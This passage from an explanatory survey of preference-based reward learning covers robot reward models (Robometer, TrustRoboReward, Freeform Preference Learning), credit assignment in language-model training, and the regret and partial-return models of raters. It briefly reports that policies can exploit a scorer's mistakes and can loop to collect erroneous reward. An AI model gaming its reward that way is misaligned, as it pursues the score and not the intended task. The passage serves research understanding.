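"Preference" here means an ordering that software derives from the outcome of a run, the instruction attached to it or the direction of time, not a person's judgement that one behaviour is better than another. People did supply some of the underlying data. Demonstrators decided what to record as a success, and human evaluators gave completion scores to the 12,379 runs from RoboArena, a project that tests robot policies in many laboratories. But none of the three rules can capture human taste. Two demonstrations that both complete the task never form an expert-against-failure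 pair, so Robometer does not learn from them which robot handled a cup more gently.

Synthetic comparisons predate Robometer, and its first rule is close to the automatic labels that Ibarz and colleagues used in Atari games. Those games had a true score to check the results against, but Robometer trains on synthetic comparisons alone for tasks that have no such score.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues give several practical reasons for working this way. Few datasets contain human preferences between robot runs. Failed runs matter because a policy in training produces many of them, but they are hard to assign progress scores to. If a robot grasps a cup, drops it and grasps it again, it is unclear whether frame 40 deserves 0.3 or 0.5, and asking people to score every frame would be expensive. It is much easier to judge that the whole run was worse than a successful one.

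Comparisons also work with untidy recordings. Many demonstrators kept recording after finishing the task, which makes the t/T targets wrong. For most datasets, the developers watched ten runs, noted when the task was complete, and set a common cutoff, which took about two minutes per dataset. The endings varied too much for this in some datasets, including one with 108,118 runs of a two-armed robot, so the developers used those datasets only for comparisons.

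In their survey, Liang and colleagues point out weaknesses in these artificial failures. Rewound videos teach the model to treat backward motion as bad, but real failures, such as dropping a cup, happen in forward motion. Pairing a video with the wrong instruction teaches the model to tell tasks apart, which is less helpful when a robot puts the right cup on the wrong shelf and gets only one detail wrong.

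### Why both videos have eight frames

If successful recordings tended to be longer than failed ones, a model could choose the winner by length alone. To prevent this, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues reduce every video in a pair to eight frames, evenly spaced between a random start and end within the run. The 2017 experiments avoided the problem because their paired clips were equally long, whereas whole robot runs vary a great deal in length. The eight frames may still carry some information about length, because frames from a longer stretch are further apart in time and the robot moves more between them.

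To score a run as it happens, Robometer processes a sample of the frames so far, always including the first and the current one. This yields a reward at every step, but the sample becomes sparser as the run gets longer. Eight evenly spaced frames of a one-minute run are almost nine seconds apart, so a robot could drop a spoon and pick it up again between two of them. The developers acknowledge that this limits how well Robometer can remember particular events in very long tasks.

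### How well it works

Robometer's training collection, RBM-1M, contains 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 types of robot, together with some videos of people. RoboReward's has about 45,000. RBM-1M's total counts some recordings more than once, because it can include several camera views of a run and the separate steps of a long task. One of its datasets contributes 216,911 trajectories cut from 34,098 recordings. Datasets that mix successes with failures make up about 13% of the total, and nearly three quarters of the trajectories in them come from simulators.

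The developers tested how well each model ranked runs on several hundred new recordings from three universities, made in scenes that none of the models had trained on. For each task, a model had to put failed, mediocre and successful runs in the right order. The developers scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and 0 if equal numbers of pairs are right and wrong.

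Robometer scored 0.64, while the smaller RoboReward model scored 0.50 and the larger one 0.47. When trained on RoboReward's data alone, Robometer scored 0.55, so its larger dataset accounts for more of its lead than its training method does. Part of the remaining gap may come from RoboReward's five-step scale, because a pair of runs given the same grade counts as neither right nor wrong.

For policy learning, the developers used π₀, an earlier VLA model from Physical Intelligence. They kept it frozen and trained a small network to steer it by setting the random noise from which π₀ generates movements. Robometer supplied the rewards and detected when an attempt had succeeded, so a person only had to reset the scene. The table shows success rates over 20 trials after about 40 minutes of practice.

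| Task | π₀ before training | With RoboReward's rewards | With Robometer's rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Put corn in a pot, then put the lid on | 20% | 20% | 70% |

The difference between 11 and 17 successes in the first row could be luck, but the difference of ten in the second row is hard to explain by luck. According to Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, RoboReward often gave the top grade when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, though, because its developers trained it to grade finished runs, not runs in progress.

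Robometer's rewards also helped policies learn from a mixture of expert and clumsy demonstrations on an SO-101 arm, a type of robot missing from its training data. The policies succeeded on average 2.4 times as often with Robometer's rewards as with the better of two alternatives, RoboReward's grades or a reward given only at the end. Robometer was also tested on detecting failures in 100 runs. Its average F1 score, which falls with both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini.

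### Do the comparisons add anything?

All three kinds of comparison come from information the developers already had, so they may not improve on progress labels alone. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested whether they do by building up the training in steps, once with simulated tasks from LIBERO and once with the full collection. They evaluated the models on tasks or scenes outside the training data. The "gap" in the table is the average difference between the final scores of successful and failed runs.

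| Training | Simulation: ranking (τ) | Simulation: gap | Real runs: ranking (τ) | Real runs: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons added, no failed runs | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Failed runs added as well | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Comparisons helped, even though the second row adds no new recordings. The model trained only on progress already tended to give later frames of a successful run higher scores. The correlation between its scores and time on the real runs was 0.93, against 0.94 for the full version. But it had learned only from successes, and it gave failed runs nearly the same final scores as successful ones. In simulation, the better reward models also led to faster learning when the tasks were closing a drawer and closing a microwave.

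The rewound videos contributed the most, although they were the most artificial of the three kinds of comparison. Removing them lowered τ on the real runs from 0.64 to 0.48, while removing the wrong instructions lowered it to 0.56 and removing the pairs of better and worse runs lowered it to 0.59. The rewound videos may have helped most because only they show progress being undone at a known moment.

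The form of the comparison also mattered. When the developers used the Bradley–Terry model, which scores each video separately, instead of having the network judge both videos together, τ on the real runs was only 0.33, about the same as with progress labels alone. They think separate scoring prevents the network from comparing details and makes training depend too much on how the scores line up from one batch to the next.

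The gain in the last row could come mostly from training on failed runs at all, so these results do not show that the model has to learn from them through comparisons. A pair made from a success and a failure contains no more information than its two outcome labels, and a model could learn from those labels directly, as RoboReward does with its grades.

### Repairing grades with comparisons

Grades and comparisons of the same robot runs can contradict each other. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini to grade individual runs from 1 to 5 and to compare runs of the same task. It also graded and compared answers to questions about the videos. In about 20% of the pairs in this training data, the item that won the comparison had the lower grade, so a model trained on both grades and comparisons would receive contradictory labels.

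The researchers trusted the comparisons and edited the grades. Suppose runs 1 to 4 have the grades 2, 1, 5 and 3, while the comparisons rank them, from worst to best, as run 2, run 4, run 1, run 3. In that order the grades read

1, 3, 2, 5

The 3 and the 2 are the wrong way round. The method looks for the smallest change, measured by the sum of squared differences, after which the grades never fall. It replaces the two offending grades with their average, 2.5, and then rounds up:

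1, 3, 3, 5

Run 1 therefore moves from a 2 to a 3, and the other grades stay the same. This technique, called isotonic regression, dates from the 1950s. Wang and colleagues prove that if the ranking is correct, the averaged grades are closer to the true ones than the originals. For example, if Run 1 really deserved a 3 and the other run a 2, averaging reduces the sum of squared errors from 2 to 0.5, although rounding brings it back up to 1.

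The editing reduces conflicts in the training data from 20% to zero, but this is partly because a tie between two grades does not count as a conflict, even if one run clearly won the comparison. The rankings must also contain no cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycles occurred in fewer than 1% of the groups, which had at most three members, and experts corrected them by hand.

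The trained model has 4 billion parameters and scored 78.0 out of 100 on a test that combines grading runs with comparing them. GPT-5 mini, its teacher, scored 78.1, and the RoboReward model of the same size scored 67.8. Nearly all the lead over RoboReward comes from comparisons, which RoboReward was not trained to make. The new model chose correctly between two runs 83% of the time, and RoboReward 58%. On grading, the task RoboReward was trained for, the new model scored 76.0 and RoboReward 74.1. Among the models with 8 billion parameters, RoboReward graded better, scoring 78.0 to the new model's 75.6.

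Editing the grades did little for accuracy either. A model trained on the unedited labels scored 77.1 overall. But editing raised consistency, the share of pairs on which a model's grades agree with its comparisons, from 65% to 72%.

The decision to trust comparisons over grades has some support. On 1,000 test items that people had also judged, the new model's comparisons correlated at 0.55 with the human judgements, and its grades at 0.42. RoboReward showed the same pattern, with 0.49 and 0.38. This fits what Shah and colleagues had found in people. But if GPT-5 mini's comparisons have a consistent bias, the editing carries it into the grades. Wang and colleagues have also not yet tested their rewards on a physical robot. They used the rewards to improve a model that generates videos of robot tasks, and three annotators preferred the improved model to one trained with RoboReward in about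 69% of 68 comparisons.

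## What raters compare: short clips, whole answers, whole robot runs

Raters may compare second-and-a-half clips of a simulated robot running, 300-word answers, or whole attempts at setting a table. When the stretch of behaviour is short, the rater's verdict applies to only a few actions, but the rater may not have seen enough to judge them. A longer stretch shows the rater how things turned out, but the reward model then has to infer which of hundreds of actions mattered, a problem reinforcement learning researchers call credit assignment.

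### Why the 2017 clips lasted under two seconds

Christiano and colleagues used clips of 1.5 seconds for the simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari. On the robot tasks they also tried single frames, again with 700 synthetic comparisons. Single frames did much worse, and the researchers estimated that matching the clips would have taken significantly more comparisons. Because the comparisons were synthetic, human confusion over still images can't explain the shortfall. In Atari, clips also reduced ties, because a clip is more likely than a single frame to include a point being scored.

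Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame, so the best length depended on how long people took to judge them. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers tried to pick the shortest length where this was true.

A made-up example shows why this is sensible. Suppose raters need three seconds to judge any clip of up to 1.5 seconds, and twice the clip's length for anything longer. A half-second clip then takes as long to judge as a 1.5-second one and is less useful. A three-second clip takes six seconds, as long as two 1.5-second clips, and is less useful than the two together. For a robot setting a table, the same rule would probably lead to much longer clips, because a rater needs more than a second or two to see what the robot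 is trying to do.

### What a clip leaves out

The two clips in a pair generally began in different situations, so Christiano and colleagues wrote instructions to keep raters from favoring a clip just because it had a better start. Raters had to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and judge only what they saw. They were to ignore whether one player had more lives left or had reached a later level. If the player was already dead when the clip began, raters were to treat the clip as average play. For Atari, they also had to play each game for five minutes first, because short clips often don't show what a game is about.

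Raters needed rules for weighing different moments even in a clip this short. In one task, a robot arm had to keep its tip close to a red dot. Under the instructions, being near the dot for part of the clip and far away for the rest counted as worse than staying at a medium distance throughout.

A clip also leaves out later consequences. A submarine that is shooting fish looks successful, even if it will run out of air ten seconds later. The 2017 method relied on reinforcement learning to handle this. If other clips show the submarine running out of air, the reward model learns to score those moments low, and the policy learns to avoid the actions that lead to them. This works as long as people can recognise each important event when it happens. They can recognise a dropped plate, but not a dishwasher being loaded so that the last plate won't fit, because no two-second stretch of the loading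 looks wrong. Something similar may explain the failure in Qbert, where the researchers suspected that short clips were confusing.

### One verdict for a whole answer

With language models, raters judged whole answers instead of excerpts, though the first answers were hardly longer than a clip. In the work of Ziegler and colleagues, the policy wrote 24 tokens, or roughly 18 words, for the style tasks and at most 75 tokens for summaries. The 2017 clips could stop in the middle of a jump, but Ziegler and colleagues made sure that the continuations ended properly. They showed raters only continuations with a full stop between the 16th and 24th token, and cut the text off there. During training, a continuation without such a full stop received a fixed reward of −1.

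Comparing whole answers to the same prompt removed both weaknesses of short clips. Neither answer starts from a better position, and the rater can see whether an explanation reaches its conclusion or a summary leaves out the main point.

When raters compare whole answers, their choice doesn't record where the fault is. Suppose a rater compares two 300-word answers about roasting a chicken, each 15 sentences long. One sentence in answer B gives an oven temperature that would leave the meat raw, so the rater picks A. B's other 14 sentences may be better than A's, but the label is a single choice covering all 600 words.

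The same happens when the policy trains on the resulting score. Methods such as GRPO give every token in an answer the same share of the credit or blame (Zhang, 2026, *From Reasoning to Agentic*). If the reward model scores a new answer one point below the policy's average, training therefore makes the 280 sound words less likely, along with the 20 wrong ones.

Training on many answers corrects this on average, because the sound sentences also appear in answers that score well. Suppose each of the 15 sentences is good or bad with equal probability, independently of the others, and the score is the number of good ones. One sentence then changes the score by one point, while the total from the other 14 varies with a standard deviation of about 1.9. The effect of that one sentence would reach twice its standard error after about 56 answers. If every sentence had its own score, one answer would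 be enough. PPO's value function can help, but it has to learn from the same whole-answer scores.

The difficulty has grown as model outputs have become longer. According to Zhang, answers in early RLHF were about 500 tokens long. DeepSeek R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and in one test of programming agents, attempts averaged about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns. If such an attempt fails because of one wrong command in the third turn, the failure also counts against dozens of correct later steps. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers on this problem, all from January 2024 to July 2026.

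### Feedback on parts of an answer

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, the first without raters. An automatic scorer measured how toxic GPT-2's text was after each sentence, and the reward for a sentence was the amount by which it lowered the toxicity. If the score rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the sentence received −0.4. These rewards add up to the starting score minus the final one, so their total is the same as a single reward at the end, apart from a constant. Only the timing differs, which makes this a clean test of credit assignment. Training with one reward at the end lowered average toxicity from 0.192 to 0.130. Rewarding each sentence lowered it to 0.081, and the model also learned faster and wrote more fluently.

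In the second experiment, people marked the errors in answers to factual questions. They agreed poorly on exactly where an error began and ended, but fairly well on whether a given sentence contained one, so Wu and colleagues trained one reward model to score each sentence for false statements. A second scored smaller pieces, split at commas and semicolons, for irrelevance and repetition, and a third scored the whole answer for completeness. The researchers compared the result with ordinary RLHF, for which the same group of workers had chosen between whole answers.

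The policy trained on marked errors made fewer factual mistakes, and its answers were more complete than the other policy's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Overall, raters preferred its answers in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's in 24.5%. If this comparison covered the same 200 questions as the rest of the human evaluation, that is 61 questions against 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

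This experiment also changed two things at once, by using smaller units and by scoring different faults separately. The second change may have mattered. The completeness model and the ordinary reward model both judged whole answers, but the completeness model picked the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, against 57.2% for the ordinary model. Because the two models had different test labels, this is only weak evidence that a narrower question is easier to learn even when the unit stays the same.

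In mathematics, the obvious unit to rate is a step of the solution. Lambert describes a process reward model as one that labels the end of each step as correct, neutral or incorrect. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) tested whether such labels work better than a single label for the whole solution. They trained reward models on identical sets of solutions and varied only the feedback, which came from a larger reward model. Feedback on steps gave the best results at every scale, from one solution per problem to 200. The alternatives were the larger model's judgment of the whole solution and a check of the final answer, which accepts solutions that are right for the wrong reasons. *TextualVerifier* (2025) reports that step-by-step feedback reached 78.2% accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems.

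Both Wu and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues largely gave up comparisons so that raters could judge smaller units. The third step of one solution usually has no counterpart in another, so the rater has to mark it right or wrong. That is feasible in mathematics, though *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human step labels as reliable but expensive and hard to scale. It instead rewards a model only for predicting whether a solution is correct, in the hope that the model learns to check the steps along the way. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that policies trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

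In ordinary conversation there is often no clear standard for judging a single step. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps comparisons of whole answers but trains the reward model to score segments of each answer. A new segment starts wherever the language model is uncertain about the next token, on the theory that the rest of a phrase is easy to predict once it has begun. An answer's score is the average of its segment scores, and training adjusts the segment scores until the averages fit the raters' choices.

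The 2017 method used a sum instead of an average, but with a sum a long answer could win just by having more segments.

The table shows results for a 3.8-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model. The win rates are corrected for answer length.

| Unit that receives a reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 18.9% |
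| Whole answer | 27.1% |
| Piece between punctuation marks | 25.6% |
| Segment | 31.1% |
| Single token | 27.8% |

Smaller units are not automatically better, because tokens are often fragments of words, and a fragment has no clear value by itself. The segments' lead also depends on how the rewards are rescaled. Yin and colleagues rescaled each reward according to its position in the answer. With simpler rescaling or none, the segment method reached only 17% to 20%, well below the result for whole answers. With the full method, segments also came first on two other models, including one with 8 billion parameters, where they scored 25.1% and whole answers scored 21.2%.

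Many newer methods for reasoning models and agents estimate a segment's value by having the model try again from that point. *SD-GRPO* (2026) describes one called SPO, which divides a chain of reasoning into segments and has the model continue several times from each boundary. If six of eight continuations from the start of a segment reach the right answer, but only two of eight from its end do, the segment probably did harm. Because these continuations take a lot of compute, *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first has a judge pick a segment that may have been decisive, and tests only that one. *SHARPO* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts each segment's credit by how far a teacher model's probabilities for the segment's words differ from those of the model being trained. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this outperformed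 plain GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

Continuing from a boundary requires a way to return to it. Zhang points out that feeding a model the earlier text again does not restore the websites or files it was working with. The problem is even worse for a physical robot.

### Freeform Preference Learning

Torne and colleagues think clips are a poor fit for long robot tasks because two clips may come from different stages of the task. If two attempts at setting a table are compared this way, one clip may show the arm carrying a plate and the other may show it laying down a fork, which gives a rater little basis for preferring either. The researchers therefore show raters two whole runs side by side.

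Whole runs have their own problem, because one run can be better in one way and worse in another. In one task, a robot had to move a slice of toast from a tray to a plate. One run might use the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another might use the spatula but drop the toast. Raters asked which run is better overall have to weigh hygiene against success, and they may do it differently each time.

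In Freeform Preference Learning, raters instead compare the runs along several axes, such as speed, smoothness and hygiene, and can describe the axes in their own words. They used their own words for the toast task, where 295 pairs of runs produced about 1,480 judgements under 41 labels. The researchers fixed the axes in advance for setting the table and for a task with a cube. The paper gives conflicting accounts of a fourth task, folding shorts.

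A single reward model handles all the axes. It is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that receives frames from a run and a question such as "What is the score for hygiene?" Because it already knows something about language, "fast" and "speed" can lead to similar scores without anyone merging them. The score is a sum over the frames, and each term can take into account everything up to that point. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model once for each axis on which the rater had a preference:

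loss = −Σ log σ( r(better run | axis) − r(worse run | axis) )

Suppose the model scores run A 1.0 for smoothness and run B 0.2, and the rater finds A smoother. The smoothness part of the loss is then 0.37. For hygiene, the model scores A −0.5 and B 0.7, and the rater prefers B, which adds 0.26 to the loss. Because the model scores the two qualities separately, it can fit both preferences. With one overall score, ranking A above B for its smoothness would have meant ignoring A's dirty fingers.

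The scores are then used to train the policy, which starts from π₀.₅, another VLA model from Physical Intelligence. The researchers rescale the scores on each axis so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average, then add them to the instruction. A run that was fairly quick but unhygienic might be labeled "speed: 0.5, hygiene: −2.1". The policy learns to imitate every run, good or bad, given its scores. When using the robot, the user includes high scores in the instruction. RECAP is similar but uses a single label for "better than expected".

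The cycle can repeat, with new runs, new comparisons and a new policy. As it repeated for the shorts, raters first checked whether each fold had happened and, once it reliably did, checked for wrinkles.

The real-world tests used a Franka arm and 20 trials per method on each task. In the cube task, the robot had to put a cube into whichever of three bowls the user wanted. Two imitation baselines used no preferences, and the second added the robot's own successful runs to the demonstrations. Two other baselines used one overall preference per pair of runs. One had as many pairs as the new method, and the other had extra pairs to bring its label count closer to the new method's.

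| Method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitation with successful runs added | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preference, same pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preference, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

Torne and colleagues report a 38-point improvement over imitation with successful runs added, a method that learns only from whether a run succeeded. Their new method beat the two preference baselines by 41 to 42 points. The evidence from a single task can be weak (11 successes against 6 with the shorts could be luck), but the new method came first on all four tasks.

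### Whole runs or separate axes?

Freeform Preference Learning differs from the 2017 method in both respects, but the experiments test only the effect of the axes. The preference baselines also compared whole runs and trained the policy in the same way, so clips can't explain their low scores, and the gain over them must come from the axes. The argument against clips on long tasks is convincing, but Torne and colleagues did not test it, since no baseline used clips. Their results do suggest that comparing whole runs is not enough, because an overall preference between whole runs did no better on average than imitating the successful ones.

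The choice of tasks explains some of the new method's lead. For the cube, each bowl was a separate axis, so the user could ask for the orange bowl by requesting a high score on that axis. A policy trained on "overall quality" had no such input, and its choice of bowl was close to random. Without the cube task, the new method still leads by a wide margin, averaging 73% against 40% for imitation with successful runs and 39% for the better of the preference baselines. The number of labels doesn't explain the remaining gap, at least for the toast and the table, where the second preference baseline had about as many labels as the new method.

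In simulation, the axes mattered most when the policy had to combine qualities. In one task, it had to put a nut on the right-hand of two pegs quickly, but the demonstrations included fast runs only for the left peg. Because speed and choice of peg were separate axes, the policy could be set to do both, and it took 253 steps on average, against 392 or more for the preference baselines. In another task, which was to put two objects into the correct boxes in the correct order without dropping them, the new method succeeded 84% of the time and the better preference baseline 79%, a difference within the margin of error.

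The axes may also restore some of the credit assignment lost when raters compare whole runs. In one table-setting example, the rewards learned along separate axes rose around the moments when the robot placed the large plate, the small plate, the cup and the cutlery. The reward learned from overall preferences jumped near the end, when nothing important was happening. Torne and colleagues point out that nobody had divided the task into stages, but in a sense the raters' questions had, because the axes included the placement of each item. Those for the shorts likewise included the quality of the first, second and third fold. A preference about the cup is easiest to explain by the frames in which the robot handles it, but an axis such as "speed" doesn't narrow down the frames in this way.

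### What a judgement costs

The 2017 raters took three to five seconds per comparison, or 12 to 20 labels a minute. Comparing text takes longer, and Wu and colleagues' workers spent about six minutes per question comparing four answers in all six possible pairs. That is about a minute per comparison, for answers of around 100 tokens and the passages needed to check them. Marking the errors in a single answer also took about six minutes, and writing a good answer from scratch took about 15.

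For whole robot runs, Torne and colleagues report only relative times. A judgement on one axis took a little over half as long as an overall preference, because the rater watches the two videos once and then answers several questions. With five axes, a rater would spend about 2.7 times as long on each pair of runs as they would giving one overall preference, and would produce five times as many labels. But those labels describe the same two runs, so they are probably worth less than five labels from five different pairs.

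## What the learned reward can depend on

To turn comparisons into a reward, engineers have to assume something about how raters choose. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a clip's appeal is the sum of the rewards at its steps, and that each reward depends only on what the robot observes and does at that step:

appeal = r(o₁, a₁) + r(o₂, a₂) + … + r(oₖ, aₖ)

Here o is an observation and a is an action. In Atari, each reward depended on the last four frames instead.

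This formula makes two assumptions. The first is that the reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. If a cup of tea looks the same after one spoonful of sugar as after three, a robot earns the same reward for adding another in either case. The second is that people judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. Under this assumption, what is likely to happen after the last frame doesn't affect their judgment, and neither does the order of events within the clip, because the formula has no discounting. Christiano and colleagues noted that this amounts to assuming the rater is indifferent about when things happen.

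### Two clips with the same total

Suppose a robot loses one point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Two clips, each three steps long, both start five steps from the goal. In one, the robot walks towards the goal and ends two steps away. In the other, it walks in the wrong direction and ends eight steps away. Both partial returns are −3, so the Bradley–Terry model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, even though almost any human rater would pick the one where the robot gets closer.

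Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the robot's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V\*(start) − [ partial return + V\*(end) ]

where V\* is the total reward that a perfect policy would still collect from a given situation. Five steps from the goal, V\* is −5. The two clips therefore have these regrets:

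- towards the goal: −5 − (−3 − 2) = 0
- away from the goal: −5 − (−3 − 8) = 6

The regret model keeps the logistic function and applies it to the difference in regret. With a difference of 6, a rater has a 99.8% chance of picking the robot heading for the goal.

Regret can also be added up step by step. A step towards the goal has no regret, and a step away has a regret of 2, one point for the step itself and one for the extra distance. The optimal advantage of an action is its regret with the sign reversed, so it is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away.

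When luck is involved, Knox and colleagues judge each action by its average result instead of its actual one. A person who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return but also some regret, because buying the ticket was a bad decision. The researchers suspect people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on how they are trained and asked. The 2017 instructions to judge only what happened in the clip pushed raters towards partial return.

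The two models agree if results are predictable and both behaviours start in the same situation and run to the end. V\*(start) is then the same for both behaviours and V\*(end) is zero, so only the partial returns differ. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if no conversation follows. The choice of model therefore matters much more for short robot clips than for single chatbot answers.

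### How people chose in a delivery game

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a van drives across a grid of 100 squares. An ordinary square costs $1 and a brick one $2, a coin adds $1, a roadblock subtracts $1, reaching the destination earns $50, and hitting a sheep loses $50. Workers on Mechanical Turk learned these amounts by driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. That left 1,812 comparisons by 50 people.

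| Model of the rater | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the average loss back into a probability. Neither model predicts single choices well, but the regret model improves on guessing by 0.12 and the partial return model by 0.07. The clips' start and end positions also affected people's choices. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the drive that had improved the van's position more.

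The researchers then learned rewards from these comparisons and computed the best policy for each reward. With about 90 comparisons or fewer, the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both always led to it. So in this game, the less accurate assumption mainly meant that the partial return model needed more comparisons. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons solely to help that model, and without them its policies did worse than driving at random.

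One small game is limited evidence about people in general. These raters knew the exact value of every event and had practised the task. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that raters must recognise good play to judge by regret. Someone who has never threaded a cable through a clip may not know which of two half-finished attempts is more promising.

### Goals that comparisons cannot reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked what could be learned from unlimited comparisons if raters followed one model or the other exactly. They call a preference model identifiable if comparing every possible pair of clips is enough to recover a reward with the same best policies as the rater's own. They proved that the regret model is identifiable. Clips made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the comparisons identify the optimal clips, which together show the best action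 in every situation.

Partial return fails this test in three cases.

In a task that can end early, changing the robot's reward from −1 to +1 per step makes staying away from the goal forever the best policy. But clips of equal length still tie on partial return, and every comparison comes out as before, because the constant added to each step's reward cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. Knox and colleagues think this problem may partly explain why researchers so often force every attempt to have the same length, as the 2017 team did when it removed early endings.

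Comparisons from a rater who never makes mistakes show the order of outcomes but not how far apart they are in value. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The rater ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss whether the win is worth 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only at 11. Occasional mistakes help because raters make more of them when two clips are close in value, so their frequency shows how large the gaps are.

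When each clip is a single step, the sum of discounted rewards has only one term, so the discount factor has no effect on it. Comparisons of these clips therefore cannot show how much the rater cares about the future. Knox and colleagues point out that this is the standard arrangement for chatbots, where a whole reply counts as one step.

These proofs show that comparisons would be more informative if people judged by regret. They do not show that people do.

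### Why partial return works anyway

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why methods built on partial return have worked so well, even if people judge by regret. The partial-return and regret models both pass a sum over the clip's steps through the same logistic function, but the first sums rewards and the second sums optimal advantages. A network trained on regret-based choices therefore learns the advantages, even if its designers call its output a reward.

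Treating advantages as rewards does little harm, and when the advantages are exact, the best policies stay the same. In the walking example, the network would learn 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. A policy that maximises these numbers walks to the goal, just as it would with the true reward. It also learns faster, because every step now shows which direction is right.

The best action in every situation should have an advantage of exactly 0, but learned advantages are never exact. If errors make the advantages around a closed loop of movements add up to more than 0, a policy that receives them as rewards can collect reward by repeating the loop forever. Knox and colleagues therefore consider it simpler and better to drop the reinforcement learning step and pick the action with the highest learned advantage.

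Their account fits the 2017 result in Enduro, where human raters rewarded mere progress towards overtaking, as someone judging by regret would. The synthetic raters followed partial return exactly and did not reward it. The account does not explain why 1,400 synthetic comparisons slightly outperformed the true reward on the simulated robots, since those comparisons also followed partial return.

### Contrastive preference learning

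Learning a reward under the regret model is awkward because calculating regret requires V\*, which depends on the reward being learned. The 2022 study avoided this problem with an approximation that it tested only on small grids.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoided the problem by never learning a reward. They used a version of reinforcement learning that pays the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied. With such a bonus, the best policy's probabilities and the optimal advantages contain the same information:

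A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a|s)

where α is the weight of the bonus. An action to which the best policy gives a low probability is one with a large regret. Substituting this into the regret model leaves a formula that contains only the policy:

P(A over B) = σ( α × [ Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) over A − Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) over B ] )

Suppose the policy gives each of the three actions in clip A a probability of 0.5 and each of the three in clip B a probability of 0.25. With α and γ both set to 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 8/9, or about 89%. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions fit the recorded choices, without using a reward model, a value function or trial and error.

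Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case of contrastive preference learning in which each clip is one step long and both clips start from the same state. Contrastive preference learning also allows longer clips. The two clips can start from different states because regret already accounts for the starting state, so nobody has to reset the scene before the second attempt.

But the loss depends only on the difference between the two sums, so many policies can fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions that aren't in the data. In a robot, such actions can lead to situations the policy has never encountered. Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected clip's sum by a factor below 1, which makes the loss fall when all the recorded actions become more likely.

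The experiments tested contrastive preference learning on six simulated tasks for a robot arm, including pressing a button and picking objects out of a bin. The data came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and the clips were 64 steps long. The baseline learned a reward under the partial return model and then optimised it with an established algorithm for fixed datasets. With 10,000 comparisons and direct access to object positions, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks. With camera images instead, the two methods did about equally well, but contrastive preference learning trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and had less than a quarter as many parameters.

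A program generated the comparisons in these tests from the regret model. The results therefore show that the method works if raters judge by regret, but whether they do was the point in dispute. The method also requires a value for how strongly the rater discounts the future, which people would find hard to state. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) still gives the original two reasons for preferring the method: summed rewards describe people's choices poorly, and the reinforcement learning step is difficult to compute.

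### Language models: the state is all the text so far

The Markov assumption barely restricts what a language model's reward can depend on. The state is the prompt plus every token written so far, so the current state and the final token together contain the entire answer, and a reward that scores the entire answer is formally Markov. Such a reward can penalise a summary for contradicting its own first sentence, because that sentence is still part of the state.

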